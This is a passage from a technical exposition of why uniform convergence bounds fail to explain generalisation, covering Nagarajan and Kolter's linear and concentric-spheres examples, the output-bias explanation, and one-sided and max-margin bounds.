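Then $\varepsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(n,\delta)\ge 1-\varepsilon$, provided that $\delta$ is not too large.

For the proof, let $\mathcal S_\delta$ be any set of samples with probability at least $1-\delta$, and draw $S$ at random. The probability that $S$ falls outside $\mathcal S_\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$, the probability that $S'$ falls outside is also at most $\delta$. Add the small probabilities that $h_S$ has a large test error or gets some of $S'$ right. If the total is below 1, at least one sample $S_\star$ avoids all four failures. Its hypothesis $h_{S_\star}$ belongs to the class, its bad dataset $S_\star'$ belongs to $\mathcal S_\delta$, and together they give

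$$|L(h_{S_\star})-L_{S_\star'}(h_{S_\star})|\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The set $\mathcal S_\delta$ was arbitrary, so every choice leaves at least one such pair.

Removing the pair of $h_S$ and $S'$ requires discarding either $S$, which removes the hypothesis, or $S'$, which removes the bad dataset. Since $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution, doing this for nearly every $S$ means discarding datasets with a total probability of about one half or more. The resulting guarantee could therefore fail on about half of all training sets.

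Making the distributions equal is the hardest part. Any classifier with zero training error gets every label wrong on its own training set with the labels flipped. But if the inputs determine the labels, flipped datasets never occur as samples from $D$, so we can exclude them all without losing any probability, and we learn nothing about uniform convergence from them. A bad dataset must have correct labels and be as ordinary a sample from $D$ as the training set.

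The dataset $S'$ was built from $S$ to defeat $h_S$, so it would be worthless as a test set. But uniform convergence requires test error and sample error to agree for every remaining pair, however the sample and the hypothesis are related. They are closely related even in the intended use, where the hypothesis was trained on the sample. The absolute value also matters, because $h_S$ does worse on $S'$ than on new data, and a one-sided bound would ignore a gap in that direction.

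### A learner that errs only on negated points

The simplest example is an artificial learner from Nagarajan's thesis. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, in any number of dimensions, and a function $h^*$ gives their correct labels. The learner outputs a classifier that matches $h^*$ except on the negative of each training input, which it labels incorrectly.

In one dimension, for example, let $h^*(x)$ be the sign of $x$, and let the training inputs be 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8. The learned classifier is correct everywhere except at −0.3, 1.2 and −0.8. Its training error is zero, and its test error is also zero because a new input has probability zero of being one of these three points. Let $S'$ consist of the inputs −0.3, 1.2 and −0.8 with their correct labels. The classifier misclassifies all three. A Gaussian centred at zero is symmetric, so $S'$ has the same distribution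 as $S$. All three properties hold with $\varepsilon=0$, and for any $\delta$ below 1/2 the tightest bound equals 1, its largest possible value, even though the algorithm has no generalisation gap.

For each hypothesis in this class, the misleading samples are those that contain at least one of its $n$ exceptional points, and together they have probability zero. If there were only countably many hypotheses, the misleading samples for all of them would still have total probability zero, so we could discard them and the bound would be zero. But the class has a different hypothesis for practically every sample, and practically every sample is misleading for some hypothesis.

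No real algorithm works like this. The learner must already know $h^*$ and must store all $n$ negated inputs, which takes about as many numbers as the training set contains. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that most of this artificiality only simplifies the proof. Their argument needs a region of error that has low probability but whose location depends closely on the training set. They suspect that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent have such regions. Their linear classifier shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce one.

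### The linear classifier

The result is stronger because it holds for a linear model, which is among the simplest classifiers. Researchers already considered uniform convergence a poor tool for methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a point by its closest training examples and has infinite VC dimension. But the infinite VC dimension is a property of the full hypothesis class, so uniform convergence might still work on a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter also had reason to expect the example to be somewhat relevant to deep learning, since very wide networks behave under certain conditions like linear models with a great many features. They don't present it as a model of such networks.

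Each input $x=(x_1,x_2)$ has $K$ signal coordinates and $d$ noise coordinates, where $K$ is small and $d$ is much larger than $n$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal part is $x_1=2yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$, so it determines the label exactly. The noise part $x_2$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance $32/d$, and is independent of the label. The squared length of the noise is close to 32, while that of the signal is $4/n$.

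The classifier predicts the sign of $h(x)=w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. It starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example to increase $y\,h(x)$. The gradient of $y\,h(x)$ is simply $yx$, so in any order and with any batch size the learned weights are

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_2^{(i)}.$$

The signal weights point in exactly the right direction, while the noise weights are a sum of the training examples' random noise.

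A prediction is correct when $y\,h(x)$ is positive. The signal contributes $y\,w_1\cdot x_1=4n\|u\|^2=4$ on every input, so

$$y\,h(x)=4+y\,w_2\cdot x_2,$$

and everything depends on how the noise in the input lines up with the noise in the weights.

On a new input, the noise is independent of $w_2$. Since $w_2$ has squared length close to $32n$, their inner product is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation close to $32\sqrt{n/d}$. If $d is large enough, this standard deviation is small compared with the signal's contribution of 4, so the signal determines the prediction.

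On a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's own noise. This adds its squared length:

$$y_i\,h(x^{(i)})=4+\|x_2^{(i)}\|^2+y_i\,x_2^{(i)}\cdot\sum_{j\ne i}y_j\,x_2^{(j)}\approx 4+32.$$

The last term has about the same small random spread as on new inputs.

The bad dataset reverses the sign of the noise in every training example and leaves the signal and the label alone:

$$S'=\{((x_1,-x_2),y) : ((x_1,x_2),y)\in S\}.$$

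The squared length now counts against the correct label, so the output is about $4-32=-28$. Negating a mean-zero Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, so $S'$ is distributed exactly like a training set. Its labels are also correct because they still agree with the signal.

The table gives the values of $y\,h(x)$ for $n=1{,}000$, with one standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Inputs | Output, $d=1{,}000{,}000$ | Error | Output, $d=100{,}000$ | Error |
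|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 36 ± 1 | 0% | 36 ± 3.2 | 0% |
| New points | 4 ± 1 | 0.004% | 4 ± 3.2 | 11% |
| Training points with noise negated | −28 ± 1 | 100% | −28 ± 3.2 | 100% |

With a million noise coordinates, the classifier gets about one in 26,000 new inputs wrong, but all 1,000 examples in the bad dataset. The tightest two-sided bound is therefore at least 0.9999. With a hundred thousand noise coordinates, the test error rises to 11%, and the bound is still at least about 0.89.

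Each of these classifiers, learned with $d=1{,}000{,}000$, has a probability of around $10^{-4400}$ of misclassifying every example in an independent sample of 1,000. The uniform bound is still close to 1 because, for nearly every sample, some other classifier in the class misclassifies every example.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper makes this precise. For any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta\le 1/4$, if $d$ is at least a constant times the larger of $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, then

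$$\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}(n,\delta)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(n,\delta)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Nagarajan and Kolter won the Outstanding New Directions Paper award for this work at NeurIPS 2019, one of the main machine learning conferences.

The proof replaces the typical values above with bounds that hold with high probability for all $n$ examples at once. If $d$ is large enough, each noise vector has squared length at least 8, and interaction with the other examples' noise changes the output by at most 2. Outputs are then at least $4+8-2=10$ on the training points and at most $4-8+2=-2$ on the training points with their noise negated. On all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, the output is at least $4-2=2$.

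The rest of the proof uses the bad-dataset argument. A random $S$ falls outside $\mathcal S_\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and so does $S'$. The proof allows another $\delta$ for a test error that is too high and $2\delta/3$ for a bad dataset that the classifier doesn't get entirely wrong. The total is $11\delta/3$, which is less than 1 for every $\delta$ up to 1/4, so uniform convergence can't give a useful bound even if the bound is allowed to fail on a quarter of all training sets.

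The bounds in the proof are loose. For $n=1{,}000$, $\delta=1/4$ and a test error of 1%, its constants require about 12 million noise coordinates. The figures in the table, which were calculated directly from the outputs, show the same failure with far fewer coordinates.

### Norms and margins in the example

The standard norm-based bound for linear classifiers fails here in an instructive way. The signal weights have squared length $4n$ and the noise weights about $32n$, so the whole weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$. The inputs have length about $\sqrt{32}$, and practically all training margins exceed 32 if $d$ is large enough. The main term of the Rademacher bound is then, before any constant factor,

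$$\frac{BR}{\gamma\sqrt n}\approx\frac{6\sqrt n\cdot\sqrt{32}}{32\sqrt n}\approx 1.06.$$

The growth of the weights cancels the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, so the bound stays at about 1 however large the training set is. The weights grow because each training example adds its own noise to $w_2$. Nagarajan and Kolter had seen weight norms grow with $n$ on MNIST, and here the cause is visible in the formula for the weights.

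$\mathcal H_\delta$ describes what this algorithm learns more finely than a bound on the length of $w$ does. It contains only weight vectors that the algorithm produces, so it already accounts for the signal weights always being exactly $2nu$ and the noise weights always being a typical draw from a known Gaussian distribution. We may also discard any set of training sets with total probability $\delta$, along with the noise weights learned on them. The theorem shows that uniform convergence fails whichever set we discard, even though nearly every member of the class has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$.

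Replacing the zero-one loss with the ramp loss, which depends on the margin, doesn't help either. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\gamma$, and is 0 for larger margins. Since it is never smaller than the zero-one loss, an upper bound on it also bounds the test error. The theorem covers this loss for every $\gamma$ up to 1.

For larger $\gamma$, low-margin predictions on new data also incur loss. Take $\gamma=8$ in the example with a million noise coordinates. The training loss is zero, but new points have margins of about 4 and so an average loss of about 1/2. The loss on the bad dataset is 1, so the uniform bound is at least about 1/2. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no choice of $\gamma$ brings the training loss plus the tightest uniform bound below 1/2 with probability $1-\delta$, so the method can never guarantee better accuracy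 than guessing.

### What the example depends on

The signal coordinates determine the labels exactly, so the labels contain no errors. The "noise" is in irrelevant features of the inputs. This result therefore differs from the constraint that Sterkenburg and colleagues derived for noisy labels, where any classifier that fits the training data must have a persistent generalisation gap. Here the gap is almost zero and uniform convergence still fails.

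This proof requires strong enough noise. The classifier misclassifies the bad dataset because the squared length of the noise, 32, is well above the signal's contribution of 4. If the noise variance were $3/d$ instead of $32/d$, the classifier's outputs on the noise-negated points would be about $4-3=1$, so it would classify them correctly and the proof would fail. Its training outputs would still be about 3 higher than its outputs on new data, so the pseudo-overfitting described earlier would remain.

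A stranger feature is that the test error rises with the size of the training set. It is roughly $e^{-cd/n}$ for a constant $c$, because each new example adds noise to the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter call this a minor artefact and sketch a remedy. In their example the algorithm recovers the direction of the signal perfectly, whereas a realistic learner would have to estimate it from the data, at the cost of an additional error of order $\sqrt{K/n}$. The total is then about

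$$e^{-cd/n}+\sqrt{K/n}.$$

If $d$ is much larger than $n\ln(n/K)$, the second term dominates, and the error falls as $n$ grows.

Another, simpler source of the artefact is the length of $u$, which is $1/\sqrt n$, so the theorem uses a different distribution for each $n$, with a weaker signal for larger training sets. Suppose we fix the distribution at the one for $n=1{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and change only the amount of data. The signal then contributes $4n/1000$ to the output, and the test error falls from about 0.26% with 500 examples to 0.004% with 1,000 and about one in 100 million with 2,000. The classifier misclassifies every point in the bad dataset in all three cases, so over this range more data improves the classifier without improving the best two-sided bound.

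If the distribution is fixed, this failure goes away as the training set grows. At 10,000 examples the signal contributes 40, which outweighs the 32 from the noise, and the classifier gets more than 99% of the noise-negated points right. Locus Lab's post concedes something similar for the neural network that Nagarajan and Kolter trained on two concentric spheres: with enough data, the network makes few mistakes on the bad dataset. They reply that uniform convergence still fails to explain the good performance up to that point. That seems right, but it limits the example to training sets that are small relative to the number of features and the strength of the signal. The example doesn't show that uniform convergence fails on a fixed problem as the amount of data grows without limit.

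The theorem does not cover explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, and the linear example reveals little about its effect. If the algorithm takes its single step on the whole training set, a penalty on the squared length of the weights changes nothing, because the gradient of that penalty is zero at the starting point. A penalty would help only if it singled out the noise weights.

If the noise weights $w_2$ are set to zero, the resulting classifier outputs $4y$ on every input and has zero test error. Only $K$ weights remain, so ordinary parameter counting gives a good bound. For $K=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the rough form $\sqrt{K/n}$ is 0.1. The theorem rules out any two-sided uniform convergence bound close to 0.1 for the original classifier, even though the two classifiers agree on all but 0.004% of new inputs when $d=1{,}000{,}000$. The small bound explains why the signal weights generalise,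 but not why the noise weights do so little harm.

### Why the result does not contradict the theory of learnability

The linear classifier seems to learn its task very well without uniform convergence. This might appear to contradict the result that a class of binary classifiers is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds for it.

There is no conflict, because learnability requires success on every distribution, while gradient descent in the example only has to do well on one. Nagarajan and Kolter support this by arguing informally that even the small class $\mathcal H_\delta$ is not learnable.

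They draw $n$ examples from $D$ and flip all the labels to get a wrongly labelled dataset $T$. They then define a harder distribution, which produces an ordinary example from $D$ half the time and a random member of $T$, with its wrong label, the other half.

For most choices of $T$, the class contains a hypothesis that classifies this distribution almost perfectly. Its signal weights are $2nu$ as usual, and its noise weights are the sum of the noise vectors in $T$, each multiplied by its wrong label. On the members of $T$, the signal contributes −4 towards the wrong label and the noise contributes about 32, so the hypothesis predicts all the wrong labels, with outputs of magnitude about 28. On ordinary examples it errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its overall error is at most $\varepsilon/2$. It belongs to the class because gradient descent would learn the same weights from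 an ordinary training set with the same noise vectors and signals that match the flipped labels.

No learning rule can reliably find a hypothesis this good. A sample of $n$ draws from the harder distribution very probably contains at most three quarters of the points in $T$. The rule can't distinguish the remaining points from ordinary examples, which have the opposite relation between signal and label, so it misclassifies the remaining points if it follows the signal and the ordinary examples if it goes against it. Nagarajan and Kolter estimate that its error is at least 1/16 for every $n$, compared with at most $\varepsilon/2$ for the best hypothesis in the class. The class is therefore neither learnable nor uniformly convergent, consistent with the fundamental theorem, yet gradient descent still classifies almost every new example from $D$ correctly.

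## Neural networks on two concentric spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter also found that uniform convergence fails to explain the generalisation of a neural network trained by standard methods. Unlike the linear example, this task has one fixed distribution, no noise coordinates and fewer dimensions than training examples.

### The experiment

The inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions. Each class is distributed uniformly on a sphere centred at the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) introduced this kind of dataset to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that they cross a classifier's decision boundary.

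The network has one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, which gives it about 100 million weights. Nagarajan and Kolter trained it by SGD with a batch size of 64 and the same loss, learning rate and stopping rule as in their MNIST experiment. They varied $n$ from 4,096 to 65,536. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, so sixteen times as much data cut it to about a quarter.

The bad dataset was built by moving every training point along its ray from the origin to the other sphere and flipping its label to match that sphere. The network misclassified all of these projected points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Projection keeps the points uniformly distributed on each sphere, and the classes are equally likely, so the projected dataset has the same distribution as the training set. The bad-dataset argument then implies that every two-sided uniform convergence bound for this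 network is at least 1 minus its test error.

Symmetry proves that the bad dataset has the right distribution, but there is no formula for the trained network, so Nagarajan and Kolter measured its errors in training runs. Extending the result to random training sets is a modest extrapolation. For $\delta=0.05$, the probability that either $S$ or $S'$ falls outside the retained set of samples is at most 0.1, so the argument works if the network has a low test error and misclassifies the whole bad dataset on more than a tenth of all training sets.

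In experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, most random points lay close to a misclassified point, even when the test error was below one in 10 million and the search for errors was restricted to the spheres. Nagarajan points out that this doesn't imply a failure of uniform convergence. Those errors are found by moving test points in whatever direction leads to a mistake, and the resulting points need not look like a sample from $D$. The bad dataset, by contrast, is made from the training points by a fixed rule that preserves the distribution.

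Nagarajan and Kolter plotted the network's predictions in a plane through the origin and two training points, where the spheres appear as two arcs. Near each training point, the decision boundary bends away from that point and past the other arc, so the network misclassifies the nearest point of the opposite class. In a plane through two random test points, the boundary has a fairly random shape but very probably stays between the arcs.

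These distortions affect few new points because the space is so large. A projected point is 0.1 from its training point, whereas the nearest other training point is typically about 1.3 away, even with 65,536 examples.

### A network with a complete proof

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a network for which they could prove every step. Each input has $d$ signal coordinates, equal to $yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $\sqrt d/2$, and $d$ noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The network has infinitely many hidden units with exponential activations. Their incoming weights keep their random initial values, so only the output weights change. After one gradient step for each training example, the output is

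$$h(z)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\exp\Big(\Big\|\frac{z+x^{(i)}}{2}\Big\|^2\Big).$$

Each training example adds weight to its own label, and this weight grows exponentially with the example's similarity to $z$. The bad dataset keeps the noise of each training example but reverses the signal and the label. The table gives the typical exponent of each weight.

| Input $z$ | Vote of the example it is or comes from | Votes of other examples with the correct label | Votes of other examples with the wrong label |
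|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | $5d/4$, for the correct label | $3d/4$ | $d/2$ |
| New point | none | $3d/4$ | $d/2$ |
| Point in the bad dataset | $d$, for the wrong label | $3d/4$ | $d/2$ |

On a new point, the votes for the correct label outweigh the votes for the wrong one. On a point in the bad dataset, a single vote of size $e^{d}$ for the wrong label outweighs up to $n$ votes of size $e^{3d/4}$ if $d$ is well above $4\ln n$. The theorem has the same conclusion as the one for the linear classifier.

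Unlike the linear case, this example only needs the number of dimensions to grow like $\ln n$. For $n=1{,}000$, $\delta=1/4$ and a test error of 1%, the constants in the proof require about 14,500 noise coordinates, compared with about 12 million in the linear case, and doubling $n$ adds only about 750. So for large $n$, the failure doesn't require more input dimensions than training examples. But the model is still linear in its trainable weights, and hardly anyone uses exponential activations, so it is less realistic than the ReLU network.

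### The role of the output bias

Nagarajan and Kolter report two limits to the spheres experiment. If the training set is too large for the width of the network and the dimension of the inputs, the network no longer misclassifies every point in the bad dataset. And if the outer sphere has radius 2 instead of 1.1, SGD learns to separate the spheres perfectly, so the network makes no errors on new points or on the bad dataset.

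Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) explain both limits in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with a squared-error loss to output $+1$ on the inner sphere and $-1$ on the outer. At infinite width, training is equivalent to finding the minimum-norm function that fits the data exactly, where the norm comes from a fixed kernel that depends on the architecture. This is the neural tangent kernel if all layers are trained, and a related kernel if only the last layer is.

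Their networks have only one bias, a constant $b$ added to the final output. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies everything except $b$ by $\alpha$, so

$$f(\alpha x)=b+\alpha\,\big(f(x)-b\big).$$

Along every ray from the origin, the output is a straight line that starts at $b$. To go from $+1$ at radius 1 to $-1$ at radius 1.1, this line needs a slope of $-20$, so $b$ must be 21.

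With $b=0$, the output can't change sign along a ray from the origin. The network can still fit every training point, because no two of them lie on the same ray, but it then misclassifies every projected point. It also misclassifies half of all new points, so it needs a nonzero bias to generalise.

Bachmann and colleagues proved that, between these extremes, the accuracy on the projected points can take only three values. For spheres of radius $r_1<r_2$, the network misclassifies all of them if $b$ is below $r_1/(r_2-r_1)$ and classifies all of them correctly if $b$ is above $r_2/(r_2-r_1)$. Between these thresholds, it classifies only the points that came from the outer sphere correctly. For radii 1 and 1.1, the thresholds are 10 and 11.

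The straight-line formula also gives the position of the decision boundary. For other directions, the table uses the average of the slopes at the two kinds of training point, which is a good approximation to the slope for large training sets in high dimensions.

| Output bias $b$ | Boundary radius at inner training points | Boundary radius at outer training points | Boundary radius in other directions | Projected points misclassified |
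|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.250 | 0.917 | 1.058 | all |
| 10.5 | 1.105 | 1.004 | 1.052 | half |
| 15 | 1.071 | 1.031 | 1.051 | none |
| 21 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 | none |

The first row reproduces the pictures from the original experiment. The boundary runs between the spheres in most directions, but it bulges past the outer sphere in the directions of training points on the inner sphere, and dips inside the inner sphere in the directions of training points on the outer one.

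Training minimises a norm, and this determines the size of $b$. A bias of $b$ adds $b^2/\beta^2$ to the squared norm, where $\beta$ is the scale of the bias at initialisation. With few training examples, fitting each one separately in its own direction adds less than a large shared bias would. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the separate fits add more in total, until a large shared bias gives the smaller norm. Bachmann and colleagues calculated, using an average over datasets in place of the actual kernel matrix, that $b$ rises towards $(r_1+r_2)/(r_2-r_1)$, which is 21 for radii 1 and 1.1. This limit is above both thresholds, so the effect disappears with enough data.

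The critical sample sizes are the values of $n$ at which $b$ crosses the thresholds. They differ between architectures and are generally larger for networks in which all layers train. In the averaged calculation, $b$ depends on $\beta^2 n$ for large $n$, so a tenfold increase in $\beta^2$ should make the critical sizes about ten times smaller. Bachmann and colleagues tested the theory on 100-dimensional spheres with radii 1 and 1.11, for which the thresholds are about 9.1 and 10.1. The accuracy on the projected points jumped at the predicted sample sizes.

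At a fixed sample size where the network had misclassified every projected point, increasing $\beta$ removed all of these errors and improved test accuracy. A finite network with two hidden layers of width 1,000, trained by gradient descent, showed the same jumps. Each training set limits how much increasing $\beta$ can help, so it may not be enough when $n$ is very small.

The same formula accounts for the experiment with an outer radius of 2. The line then has to fall by 2 over a distance of 1, which requires a bias of only 3. The network classifies every projected point correctly once $b$ exceeds 2. Nagarajan and Kolter used a different loss and a finite network, so this explanation of their result is plausible but unproven.

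### Does the failure persist when the spheres are further apart?

Nagarajan and Kolter offer what they call a very informal argument that the failure partly persists at radius 2. A bound used in practice makes only weak assumptions about the distribution, such as a limit on the length of the inputs, so it must hold for every distribution that satisfies them. If the boundary between the distant spheres is still uneven near the training points, we could choose two new spheres close to the boundary and project the training points onto them so that the network misclassifies them all. The projected points would look like a sample from another distribution that satisfies the assumptions, for which the bound must also hold.

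They report no measurements of this unevenness, but it occurs in the infinite-width model. With radii 1 and 2 and $b=2.5$, the network classifies every projected point correctly, but its boundary is at radius 1.67 in the directions of inner training points, 1.43 in those of outer ones and about 1.54 elsewhere. On new spheres of radius 1.48 and 1.60, the network would classify most random points correctly but misclassify all the projected training points.

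This argument applies only to bounds that make little use of the data, which were already the weakest ones, so it doesn't restore the claim about the tightest bound. The network learned from spheres of radius 1 and 2, so it belongs to the hypothesis class for the new spheres only if the same class must be used for both distributions. A class defined by a limit on the norm of the weights may meet this condition, but the algorithm-dependent class does not. A bound can also take different values on different samples. For example, a margin-based bound could be small for points far from the boundary and large for points close to it.

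### What remains of the original claim

Bachmann and colleagues confirm the central observation by proving for infinitely wide networks what Nagarajan and Kolter had only measured. Below the critical sample size, a network can do well on new points while every two-sided bound is nearly vacuous.

Their remedy doesn't show that uniform convergence works above that size either. It removes one bad dataset, but a small bound would require that no typical sample is misleading for any network in the class. They don't derive such a bound.

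The experiment loses much of its value as evidence about neural networks in general, because the labels depend only on the distance from the origin, and a ReLU network with a small output bias is unusually bad at using that distance. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from this mismatch and doesn't carry over directly to other datasets. This seems the right default assumption, but they inferred it from the mechanism on the spheres without testing other datasets.

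### Simple at large scale, complex near the training points

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally gives overparameterised deep networks a decision boundary that is simple at a large scale but has many microscopic fluctuations. They think the large-scale simplicity makes the networks generalise, while the fluctuations prevent uniform convergence from explaining why. They illustrate this with linear models of the form $h(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, which very wide networks resemble. Here $\phi(x)$ is a large set of random features, and they suppose that the learned weights split into two parts, $w=w_1+w_2$.

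The part $w_1$ determines the output on most new inputs and has a simple boundary, so uniform convergence might give a good bound for it. The part $w_2$ consists of meaningless signals that gradient descent picked up from the training set. It hardly affects the output on most new inputs, but it distorts the boundary in improbable regions whose location depends on $S$. In the linear example, $w_1$ corresponds to the signal weights and $w_2$ to the noise weights. The conjecture would also explain why researchers had obtained better bounds for compressed or randomised networks, since compressing or randomising a network may suppress $w_2$.

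Bachmann and colleagues tried to find a split of this kind on the spheres. They decomposed the learned function into the eigenfunctions of its kernel, a standard set of components, and kept the one that contributes most to fitting the labels. This component alone classified the training points and new points perfectly, but with small training sets it still failed on the projected points. None of the other combinations they tried did better than random guessing there, so the two-sided bound is still at least about 1/2. The straight-line formula makes this failure less surprising, because every component is a weighted sum of the same kernel functions and so also changes linearly along each ray. The result is evidence against the most obvious way to separate the two parts, but a different split might still work.

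A related structure exists in kernel regression. *Mind the spikes* (2023) describes kernels that add a very narrow component to a smooth one. The minimum-norm interpolator then approximates a smooth function that predicts well, plus sharp spikes that fit the noisy training labels. It is consistent even when the number of dimensions is fixed, meaning its test error approaches the lowest achievable value as $n$ grows. This shows that a predictor can be simple at large scales and complex at small ones, but the spikes come from a kernel designed to produce them. It isn't evidence that SGD produces them in ordinary networks, or that they occur without label noise.

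A direct test on natural images would need a rule that turns each training image into another, equally typical image that has a known label and that the network misclassifies. Symmetry provides such a rule on the spheres, but no similar symmetry is known for photographs. Ordinary adversarial examples can't replace it, because the altered images may not follow the distribution of natural ones. Results about spheres may also transfer poorly to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real images don't fill a sphere uniformly and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension, and concludes that the geometry of spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Nagarajan still presented the idea as a conjecture in his 2021 thesis, and a brief literature search found no later test of it on natural data, though one may exist.

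## One-sided bounds and large-margin classifiers

The bad-dataset argument rests on a classifier that does well on new data and badly on one other sample. This does not prevent a guarantee of low test error, because such a guarantee only needs an upper bound on test error minus sample error, which is about $-1$ here.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, raise this objection to the 2019 theorem and to a similar theorem of their own about linear regression. They describe the pair that causes the failure as "not a particularly concerning failure mode". Nagarajan and Kolter had already conceded that their argument doesn't apply to one-sided bounds. They respond that existing techniques bound both directions at once, and argue that this is true even of the PAC-Bayesian bounds that usually appear in one-sided form. The Rademacher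 bound, for example, is the same in both directions, so in their linear example it must be close to 1 even for the algorithm-dependent class. They knew of no easy way to make such a technique purely one-sided.

### A one-sided bound that always exists

If the distribution is known, a good one-sided bound exists whenever the algorithm works. Suppose the learned classifier has test error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Keep only the good outputs:

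$$\mathcal H_{\text{good}}=\{h_S : L(h_S)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

This class contains the algorithm's output with probability at least $1-\delta$. An error on a sample is never negative, so for every $h$ in the class and every sample $T$,

$$L(h)-L_T(h)\le L(h)\le\varepsilon.$$

Zhou and colleagues give this proof for consistent algorithms, where $\varepsilon$ can approach the lowest achievable error as $n$ grows. No samples need to be discarded. For the artificial learner that errs only on the negatives of its training inputs, the tightest two-sided bound is 1 and the one-sided bound is 0.

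This may not explain anything, because we must already know which outputs have low test error to define $\mathcal H_{\text{good}}$. If we also know that the algorithm nearly always produces such an output, we no longer need a bound. Zhou and colleagues call whether this counts as an explanation essentially a matter of viewpoint, since a proof can go from uniform convergence to low test error or the other way round.

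Nagarajan and Kolter also use complete knowledge of the distribution to define their smallest class, but they are proving an impossibility. A bound that fails for someone who knows the whole distribution also fails for anyone who knows less. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a positive result, because the extra knowledge may already contain the conclusion. A fair test of one-sided bounds must therefore limit what the person choosing the class knows about the distribution.

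### One class for two distributions

In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022), Glasgow, Wei and colleagues place only a weak restriction on the hypothesis class. They call a class useful for an algorithm and a distribution if it contains the algorithm's output with high probability, and they require the same class to be useful for at least two distributions whose true labels are opposite.

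Their linear problem is a version of Nagarajan and Kolter's. Fix a vector $\mu$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. An example with label $y=\pm1$ has the input

$$x=y\mu+\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction perpendicular to $\mu$. The opposite distribution has $x=-y\mu+\xi$. Both distributions produce exactly the same inputs and disagree about every label. Whoever chooses the class may know the distribution of the inputs completely, including the line along which the signal lies. The only thing they may not build into the class is which end of that line has the label $+1$.

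The results depend on a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\kappa=\frac{n}{d\sigma^2}.$$

The noise in one example has a squared length of about $d\sigma^2$. If we multiply each training input by its label and average the results, the signal keeps its length of 1 and the squared length of the noise falls to about $d\sigma^2/n$, which is $1/\kappa$. If we rescale Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example so that its signal has length 1, then $\kappa=1/8$ for every $n$.

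Glasgow and colleagues identify two thresholds for $\kappa$. Classifiers with nearly the largest possible margin generalise when $\kappa$ is above the lower threshold, and uniform convergence fails, even in its one-sided form, when $\kappa$ is below the upper one. In the linear problem the thresholds are 0 and 1, so both results hold for any fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 if $d/n$ is large enough.

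### A worked example

Take $n=1{,}000$ examples in $d=100{,}000$ dimensions with $\sigma^2=0.02$. Then $d/n=100$ and $\kappa=0.5$. Since the scale of the weights doesn't affect predictions, we compare only weight vectors of length 1 and write them as

$$w=a\mu+bv,\qquad a^2+b^2=1,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\mu$. We can call $a$ the signal weight and $b$ the noise weight. The output on a training example, counted as positive if it is on the correct side, is $a+b\,y_i\,v\cdot\xi_i$.

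In so many dimensions, the 1,000 noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The best choice of $v$ points along the sum of the $y_i\xi_i$, which makes $y_i\,v\cdot\xi_i$ about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}=1/\sqrt\kappa\approx1.41$ on every training example. A classifier that ignores the signal can therefore separate the training data with a margin of 1.41, compared with a margin of 1 for a classifier that uses only the signal.

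The best combination does better than either. Maximising $a+b/\sqrt\kappa$ gives

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}}\approx0.58,\qquad b=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa}}\approx0.82,\qquad \gamma_{\max}=\sqrt{1+\frac1\kappa}\approx1.73.$$

Here $\gamma_{\max}$ is the maximum margin, the largest value that the smallest training margin can take. A single gradient step from zero, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, produces signal and noise in the same proportion as the maximum-margin classifier, so it comes very close to that classifier.

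On a new example, the noise is independent of $v$. The signal still contributes 0.58, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $b\sigma\approx0.12$. The classifier errs only if the noise falls five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about three times in 10 million. In general the number of standard deviations is $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, so at a fixed $\kappa$ the test error shrinks quickly as $d/n$ grows.

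Memorised noise contributes about 1.15 of the training margin of 1.73, twice as much as the signal, and almost none of that contribution carries over to new data.

### A classifier that fits the sample and fails on new data

If we reverse the signal in every training example but keep its noise and label the same, we get a typical sample from the opposite distribution. The maximum-margin classifier for this flipped sample has the same noise weights as before, but its signal weight is $-0.58$.

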